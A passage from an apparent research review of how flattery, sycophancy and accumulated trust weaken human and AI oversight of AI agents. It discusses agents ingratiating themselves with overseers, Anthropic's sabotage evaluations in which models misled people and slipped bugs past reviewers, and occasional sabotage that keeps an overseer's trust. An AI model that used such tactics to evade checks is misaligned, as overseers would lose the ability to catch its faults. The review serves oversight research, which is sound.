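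Doctors who had received a single meal were more likely than those who had received none to prescribe the promoted drug over its alternatives, after adjustments for their specialty, practice and total prescribing. The odds were 1.18 times as high for the statin rosuvastatin, 1.52 and 1.70 times for two blood-pressure drugs, and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Desvenlafaxine had the largest ratio but was the least used, at 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, and multiplying the odds by 2.18 would raise that share to only about 1.3%. Rosuvastatin's share would rise from 8.8% to about 10.2%. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at still higher rates.

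DeJong and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim that the meals caused the prescriptions. Companies may invite doctors who already favour their drugs. Many of the prescriptions also came before the recorded meals, because the payment records covered August to December 2013 while the prescriptions covered the whole year. A meal may also come with a sales pitch, and the pitch, rather than the meal, could persuade a doctor to change a prescription.

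If the meals did have an effect, it probably came from gratitude, familiarity or the conversation over the food, since a $20 lunch is worth little to a doctor. A model could produce all three without buying anything. But Gordon's near-zero figure for favours is a reason for caution, because the studies behind it included experiments in which researchers controlled who received a favour.

### Auditors whom the audited firms paid

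The clearest causal evidence from a real workplace concerns money. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to have their emissions measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

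All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the trial, and the researchers randomly put half into a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurement.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

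Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, and many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not require more honest auditors. The plants under the new system then reduced their pollution.

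The trial shows that the new system caused the change, but not which of its four parts were responsible. The old system already had formal safeguards, including a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant and the threat of losing certification. They did little good while the regulator treated its review of the reports as a formality. The same could happen at a company that kept its sign-off procedures after people had stopped reading what they signed.

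The auditors studied by Duflo and colleagues slanted their reports in their clients' favour to keep their business. The study did not test whether the auditors liked their clients. An AI system cannot hire or dismiss its evaluators, so the closest parallel is the AI company, which may choose and pay the people who test its models. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it gives the company, not the model, influence over the evaluators.

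Auditors with an incentive to lie can respond to an incentive to tell the truth. A manager who has come to like an agent might respond less readily, because he probably thinks his judgment is already honest. Independent checks would still expose his errors, whatever their cause.

### Liking, payment and dependence

Studies of flattery apply to AI systems more directly than studies of payment do, since a model can say pleasant things but has no money to offer. But a model does supply labour, and a team that relies on an agent to meet its deadlines has a material interest in keeping it, even if nobody on the team is fond of it. That interest is more like an auditor's financial interest in a client than a flattered executive's fondness for the flatterer. It may be stronger for the people who know the agent best, because they use it most. It can also arise from honest good work, so it is not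 evidence that the agent has ingratiated itself.

A model can also reach more people than a human flatterer can. An ambitious employee can cultivate a few superiors, while his colleagues may be cultivating others. The same model may work with every engineer, evaluator and manager involved in a decision, adjusting its manner to each without getting tired or irritable. Asking several people usually helps because their separate errors cancel out, but this works less well if the same model has ingratiated itself with all of them.

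Suppose a company compares two equally good systems, and each evaluator's ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. One system flatters the evaluators, which raises each one's rating of it by 0.31, the average effect Gordon found for flattery. That system wins about 59% of the time with one evaluator and about 76% of the time with ten who rate independently. Any bias the evaluators share affects the result more as the panel grows, because their chance errors mostly cancel and the bias does not. The true gain in a performance rating is probably smaller than 0.31, since Gordon found a smaller effect on ratings than on liking.

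Flattering everyone also has drawbacks. A compliment appeals partly because it singles a person out, and engineers who compare notes will soon discover that an AI agent calls all their plans elegant. If two managers find that the agent praised their incompatible plans in the same week, they have reason to doubt every copy of the model, whereas an employee caught flattering two rivals damages only his own reputation.

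## Experiments with flattering and agreeable AI

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The people it flattered knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt happier, believed they had performed better and thought more highly of the computer than those who got plain feedback. Sincere praise had much the same effect. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. One would not expect this from the near-zero effect Gordon found for favours among people.

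These results may be out of date. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the original study behind the theory that people treat computers as social actors, and found that people no longer treat desktop computers that way. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for new technology. Chatbots are newer than 1990s desktops and much better at conversation, but the staff of an AI company use chatbots all day, so any novelty may wear off soonest for them.

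### Telling people they were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement from a modern chatbot raises people's trust in it. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts included requests for personal advice, statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

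The 49% seems to mean percentage points. The Reddit posts had a human endorsement rate of zero by design, and the models endorsed 51% of them. When the models took a side, they sided with users far more often than people did. But for the advice requests, the rate leaves out answers that did not clearly endorse or reject the user's action, which were most of them. The median model gave only 885 countable answers to 3,027 requests.

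Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Under the instructions in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

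After the live chat, people whose AI had taken their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The imagined disputes produced larger differences. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose AI had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had supported them.

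People also trusted the supportive model more. After the live chat, they rated it 8% higher on capability and dependability and 9% higher on honesty and integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The published confidence intervals imply that each difference was roughly 0.3 standard deviations, close to the average effect Gordon found for flattery among people. Agreeing with someone about a quarrel is no evidence of competence, yet it raised trust in the model's competence about as much as trust in its character. If engineers respond the same way, they might also place undeserved trust in code written by an agent that praised their plans.

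In one of the experiments, participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed that a person had, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Participants also called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as others used those words for the critical one.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. Some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of a model that called their conduct unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval, which made a neutral condition hard to create. An agent at work would rarely condemn an engineer's morals. It would usually choose between mild agreement and mild criticism, so the effect on trust would probably be smaller.

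*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Participants generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but it appeared early and lasted throughout the study. It was associated with feeling understood and being in a good mood, but not with greater certainty. Participants seem to have been drawn to the AI because they enjoyed its company, which is closer to ingratiation than to persuasion.

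### Praise can give agreement away

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's agreement and praise independently. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The model either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

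| Manner | Adopted the participant's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the model seem less authentic when it was complimentary but more authentic when it was neutral. Several participants who received both praise and agreement found the model disingenuous, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose model agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because of the quality of his arguments, not because of its programming.

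Sun and Wang found that people who saw the model as more authentic also trusted it more. But they measured both in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot show that one caused the other. The effects were also small, with the combination of manner and agreement explaining only about 2% of the variation in perceived authenticity. Praise separately made the model seem more like a social being, which was associated with higher trust.

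An engineer's agent is likely to resemble the model that agrees in a neutral tone. If a company responded to complaints about flattery by removing only the compliments, it might only make the agreement harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that tone matters less than content. A friendly style did not change how strongly the replies affected people's judgments of a dispute, and taking the user's side increased trust in the model's character less when the reply was warm.

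### Advice that weakened people's first leanings

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that agreeable AI distorts decisions. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger and judging a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and either behaved like an ordinary consumer product or had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

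Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and on all 30 tasks it tended to agree and to flatter. If people took this at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as

change in gap = effect of chat on those leaning up − effect of chat on those leaning down

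where "up" means towards a higher answer, such as investing more. The chat lowered the answers of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216. Without a chat the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, which means that the chatbot closed about a fifth of the distance between them. The estimates pointed in this direction on 25 of the 30 tasks, and moral or subjective questions did not differ detectably from the rest. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the gap to grow.

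The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they did not know. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the view they leaned toward, and on tasks with a correct answer, talking to it made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect some flattery and correct for it. An engineer who knows that an agent rates every plan two points too high on a ten-point scale will read its 8 as a 6, and the flattery does no harm. But if an update raises the inflation to three points and she does not notice, she will still read an 8 as a 6 when the plan deserves a 5.

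Two further results fit this explanation. The gap was about the same after chatting with the more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations supported the user, as with no chat. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, which is good news for AI companies because their staff know how chatbots talk.

But people can correct only for a bias they know about. An engineer could not simply subtract two points if the agent, like the model trained by Williams and colleagues, flattered only susceptible people. She also could not recover an objection that the agent had left out. A theoretical paper by Chandra and colleagues (2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion, given in its title: *Sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling, even in ideal Bayesians*.

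Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be chance, but none of them suggests that participants wanted more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones from September 2026. They found that every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but saw no upward trend since 2024.

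### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. An ordinary chatbot can improve decisions overall but improve them less than a franker one would. Both teams found that more sycophancy left people closer to their original view.

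The two studies' results conflict more directly on what people prefer. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic model higher and were more willing to use it again, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic one. People may like a moderate amount of agreement, more than a hostile model offers but less than a gushing one does. The subject could matter too, since most people care more about being right in a quarrel with a friend than about the best way to divide an imaginary budget. If people do prefer a moderate level, competition for customers would not make models ever more sycophantic, but it might keep them about as sycophantic as they are now.

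Neither result settles whether people trust AI too much. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's decisions, but not how much they trusted the chatbot or whether they checked what it told them. People became more confident after talking to it, even on questions with no correct answer. Sun and Wang found differences in trust but no significant overall change in opinions about driverless cars. An engineer could likewise still form her own opinion of a research plan while becoming less careful about the agent's code, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss the change.

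The results may also depend on the kind of question. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues, though deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did. They also cite evidence from Batista and Griffiths (2026) that using AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. That evidence comes from a classic reasoning task, rather like research, in which people test examples to discover a hidden rule.

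Sycophancy is also an unreliable way for an AI system to gain power, because a model that agrees with everyone will agree with its critics too. Suppose a security engineer is inclined to refuse an agent access to the training machines and asks it for advice. A sycophantic agent would give her good reasons to refuse, just as it would encourage a manager who already wanted to grant the access. Agreement therefore helps the system mainly with people who are already on its side, unless the goodwill carries over to later decisions.

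### What persuades people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of how AI changes minds. In the persuasive conversations, which averaged nine minutes, the model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after.

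When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved 8.3 points more than in a control group. When they told it to focus on facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.6 points. Two techniques that depend more on rapport did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and an exchange of personal experiences. Giving the model information about the person, such as their existing opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average.

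Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

A second large study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), looked at elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025), the models in both studies persuaded people by overwhelming them with factual claims, some of them invented, and tailoring the messages contributed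 little.

Information therefore seems to account for most of the persuasion in a short conversation with a stranger. However, these studies did not vary how much people liked the model. Deep canvassing is a poor substitute for such a test because a model might do it badly. The personal information used for tailoring came from questionnaires, whereas an agent that had worked with an engineer for months would know which arguments she had accepted before and which colleagues she listened to. The small effect of tailoring in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent could do.

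If information persuades best, an agent's reports may give it more influence than its friendliness does. An agent that runs an experiment often writes the summary too, and could fill it with facts that favour one decision. Staff can check facts more easily than they can discount charm, if they take the time. Participants in the political experiments had only a few minutes to check facts, and little reason to do so.

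Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that selection can easily make a model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. A company that rewarded an agent whenever engineers accepted its proposals would similarly be selecting for persuasiveness, even if nobody intended to.

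### The missing overseers

Almost none of the participants in these experiments resembled the people who oversee AI systems. Researchers recruited most of them online from the general public. Participants usually talked to the AI for a few minutes, and the longer, three-week study concerned personal advice. The closest they came to an oversight decision was choosing whether to use the same chatbot again. Nobody decided how closely to monitor a system, whether to retrain it or what it could access.

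Experts might resist better, because they can test an agent's claims and know that models flatter, but they don't necessarily know how AI affects people. The researchers who wrongly predicted Conlon and Schwardmann's result included computer scientists, who did no better than economists. Experts may also be harder for colleagues to correct. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI sycophancy usually happens in private, one-to-one conversations, whereas people often flatter each other in front of an audience. A company could keep records of its agents' conversations, but colleagues would have to read them to find flattery that they would notice at once in a meeting.

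A more relevant experiment would give teams of engineers equally capable agents for several months and make some of the agents more agreeable while keeping their tone neutral. Researchers would plant the same faults in every agent's work, then compare how much of the work each team read and how much access each team was willing to grant. The main difficulty would be keeping the agents equally capable, because an agreeable agent points out fewer flaws in other people's plans. A team that noticed this might trust the agent less, with good reason.

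## Experiments on how people supervise automation they trust

A team can stop checking an agent's work even if nobody on the team particularly likes the agent. If the agent keeps getting things right, reading its work starts to seem like a waste of time and sometimes is. Suppose an engineer takes 10 minutes to read a change, and a fault she misses takes 5 hours to repair later. Even if she catches every fault when she reads, reading saves time only if more than one change in 30 is faulty. If the agent errs once in 100 changes, she should let small changes through unread.

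The answer changes if a fault would waste 5,000 hours, perhaps by ruining a training run. Reading each change is then worthwhile unless fewer than one in 30,000 is faulty. An ordinary track record is too short to establish a rate that low. After n checked tasks without a fault, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need some 90,000 clean tasks. Even then, it would have to assume that the agent would behave the same way on the next task, which a strategic agent might not do.

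Fault records also become misleading when people check less. If an agent makes 20 faults in every 1,000 changes, careful readers who catch 90% of them find 18 and miss 2. If those readers become careless and catch only 30%, they find 6 and miss 14. The agent then seems three times as reliable to the team, which looks like a good reason to check even less.

John Lee and Katrina See set out much of the vocabulary for this problem in their review *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, and that trust should follow how a system's ability varies across functions and over time. They also separated three things trust can rest on: how well a system has performed, how it works, and what it is for. A clean record is mostly evidence about performance, but a team may come to trust the system's purpose as well.

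### Missed failures in a flight simulator

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and follow events less closely, so they are least prepared to step in when they have to.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) studied one part of this problem, which researchers call complacency. In the experiment, 24 adults did three flight tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. Automation did most of the gauge monitoring.

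Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. All participants knew that the automation sometimes failed.

For one group, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, the automation's reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Its average reliability was therefore the same for both groups.

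The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of its failures. People with constant automation kept catching far fewer, although the two groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges unaided. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

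The reliability level of the constant automation made no significant difference to how well people supervised it. People whose automation missed 7 malfunctions in every block did about as badly as people whose automation missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would make people complacent, because people settle early on an opinion of a device that always behaves the same way. An agent that produced consistently mediocre work could also make its supervisors complacent.

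Participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks. In the 1993 journal version of the work, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only job, whether or not reliability varied. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other work competes for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

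Engineers who use agents are nearly always in this position, because the point of an agent is to free them for other work. But judging a piece of code can take an hour, whereas the participants could read a drifting pointer at a glance. The participants also had nothing to lose if they missed a failure. An engineer who will have to repair the damage herself has a better reason to check, though checking also takes her more time.

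### Doctors who received wrong advice

Besides failing to check automation out of complacency, people sometimes look at a wrong recommendation and accept it. The best-measured cases of this come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

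| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Ten correct suggestions are a very short record, and doctors who had worked with a system for months might trust it more. But every group saw the ten correct cases, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this record on the errors from that of a general readiness to believe an AI product.

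*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved alone, while correct advice helped them greatly. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. This is worrying for safety research, where checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

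People can also trust AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a system that made suggestions while doctors talked to simulated patients, found signs of overreliance. But it also cites an earlier randomised study in which giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on written cases by itself. The doctors in that study evidently failed to make use of GPT-4's ability.

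The influence may be weaker in real clinics than in simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients whom a chatbot had helped to prepare for the appointment. The researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and a statistical classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The notes should have looked different if the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

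This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the trial did not plant errors, and researchers need to know where an AI's mistakes are to learn whether people catch them. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound, doctors who copied them and doctors who ignored them would often have written much the same thing.

### Managers and the AI "employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, planted errors in office documents to test whether the name people give an AI affects how well they check it. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. About 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

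In the experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw the same drafts, with the same errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, others that the writer was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that it was Alex, a human employee.

Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It seemed to affect only managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts.

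| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for a further review when this could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Accuracy here combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their objections that were justified, and both fell. The drop of 0.07 is about 16% of the score for the AI tool. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in errors found at 18%. BCG's summary of the article leaves out that this reduction applied only to this minority of managers.

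The effect needs confirmation. If the minority made up 23% of the final sample, it contained about 190 people, or about 60 per label. Wiles and colleagues assigned labels at random but could not do the same with employers, and companies that put AI on their charts differ from others in many ways. They checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could account for the pattern, but none of these factors reproduced it.

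The descriptions differed in length of service as well as label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3 less because they assumed its work had been satisfactory for those six months. The human Alex had been there just as long, and managers did not review his drafts less accurately, so length of service alone cannot explain the result. It might still matter more for an AI, because people may expect its quality to stay the same.

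AI companies probably more closely resemble the minority of firms whose charts list AI agents, since such charts were most common in large firms and in technology and finance. The shift in responsibility is also a bad sign for oversight. Wiles and colleagues point out that nobody can discipline an AI system, so when a manager passes responsibility to one, it no longer rests on anyone who could face consequences.

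Asking for another review when in doubt protects a company only if it does not make people less careful. Two readers who each independently catch 70% of faults will together miss 9%. If each relies on the other and catches only 40%, they will together miss 36%, more than the 30% that one careful reader would miss.

### Models that researchers told to mislead

ALEX-3's errors came from the researchers, and no AI was trying to hide them from anyone. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment in which AI assistants did try to mislead people. It used Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now long out of date. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without an AI's help. Anthropic's researchers secretly told some of the assistants to steer people to the wrong decision without arousing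 suspicion, more aggressively in some versions than in others. A control version did not try to influence anyone.

People who worked with the most aggressive version made the correct decision less often but found it more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work, while others seemed to accept its advice without scepticism. Anthropic therefore thought that apathy or excessive trust, more than skilful manipulation, might explain some of the bad decisions.

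The experiment was small and artificial, and participants had not worked with the model before. A model they had worked with for six months might not have needed to be aggressive. Anthropic suggested simulating more realistic levels of trust, and letting a model use social engineering (manipulating people) to keep them from examining its code. The second proposal is close to a direct test of strategic ingratiation.

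Later work has addressed only parts of this topic. Wiles and colleagues tested experienced managers on work from their own field, but no model was trying to deceive them. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political persuasion, where nobody was supervising the model. Dassanayake and colleagues had noted the lack of a test of whether a model could talk people into disabling oversight, and neither experiment provided one.

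### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervision gets worse over time, because using AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

Someone who uses an agent has to do her own work while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After enough harmless requests, she stops paying attention to what she approves, which programmers call approval fatigue. Serious oversight takes slow, deliberate thought, but a stream of routine decisions encourages quick thinking, and people do not easily switch between the two in the middle of a task.

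A supervisor's skills also fade when she stops using them. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study in several medical centres that raised the concern that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies became less skilled. They also cite early evidence of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. A 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues looked at experienced developers who supervised coding agents, the participants most like the staff of an AI company. These developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

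The last step in the argument is that if a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, it will reward whatever gets a tired overseer to click "approve". Training would then favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the overseer's next decision even more careless. Selected pleasing could arise this way without anyone wanting to be flattered. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not report a case of it.

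Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also respond to the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, that explanations can themselves be wrong, and that screen design cannot fix an exhausting work schedule.

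The third objection is that well-aligned systems will not need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences cannot produce such systems if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. Their reply is strongest against training methods that rely on human approval. A company could also train a model on answers it had checked against the facts, which would reduce the damage done by tired raters.

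The evidence for lasting harm is too thin to support the argument. Some of it consists of blog and forum posts by people who found the work mind-numbing. The colonoscopy and essay studies were of people who let AI do part of their task, so they are not evidence that careful reviewing damages judgment. An engineer who reads every change closely is still practising reading code, so the main danger may be that engineers approve work they have not really read. Even that would weaken oversight, which is the third link in the argument.

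### AI systems as overseers

If people tire of checking, a company might hand the job to another model, which doesn't tire. But models with a memory of earlier work can also come to trust a reliable partner. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents have to find a four-part password. Each agent has the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see only who has endorsed the answers. It can pay a coin to check another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random.

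Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a teammate who was always right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
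| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, while the two smaller ones cut it much less. A company that switched to a more capable overseer could therefore get one more inclined to stop checking.

The figures count every check, including those on the other copies of the model. Without memory, only 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on the scripted teammate, so most of their reduction in checking must reflect growing confidence in the team as a whole. The game was also very simple, whereas an overseer reviewing another system's research would have many more reasons to be suspicious or impressed. Chen ran the condition with the reliable teammate only five times per model.

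Failures brought some of the checking back. When the scripted teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1.3 checks a game to 2.5, still only about half as many as it made without memory. Opus and Sonnet also kept checking the teammate more for longer after two failures in a row than after two failures spread apart. An agent that sabotaged its work only occasionally might therefore regain the overseer's confidence each time by doing plenty of good work in between.

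Checking less helped in this game. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every scenario, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust anyone, had the lowest. In the scenarios where the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody volunteered. But the scripted teammate only made mistakes, and never built up a good record in order to exploit it later. Checking less could have been disastrous against a teammate that did, like Sobel's patient enemy.

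A company can erase an AI overseer's memory before every review, which it cannot do with a person. In Chen's game, this restored most of the checking. It would also remove an overseer's goodwill towards a familiar agent, but not a general preference for confident prose learned in training. But the company would pay for more checks, and the overseer could not notice a pattern of small faults across many tasks unless another system kept the history.

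More capable overseers may still be better at finding faults when they do look. In another of Anthropic's 2024 tests, one model tried to slip harmful bugs past a second model that was reviewing its code. The attacker succeeded about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewer's only task was to examine the attacker's work, so it had no reason to skip checks. In another test from the same set, researchers secretly told an overseer to rate harmful conversations as harmless. It lowered the ratings, but a second monitoring model became more suspicious as it did so.

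### Remedies and their costs

Telling people to be careful does little by itself. The participants in the flight simulator knew that the automation failed, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's answer does not consistently reduce the bias either, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

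Making people think before they see the answer has better support. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that interventions that forced people to engage with a decision reduced their overreliance on AI. For example, an engineer might write down what she expects an experiment to show before she opens the agent's report. This takes time, and there is early evidence that users like such systems less, so a company that chose its review software by staff satisfaction would tend to discard the versions that reduced overreliance.

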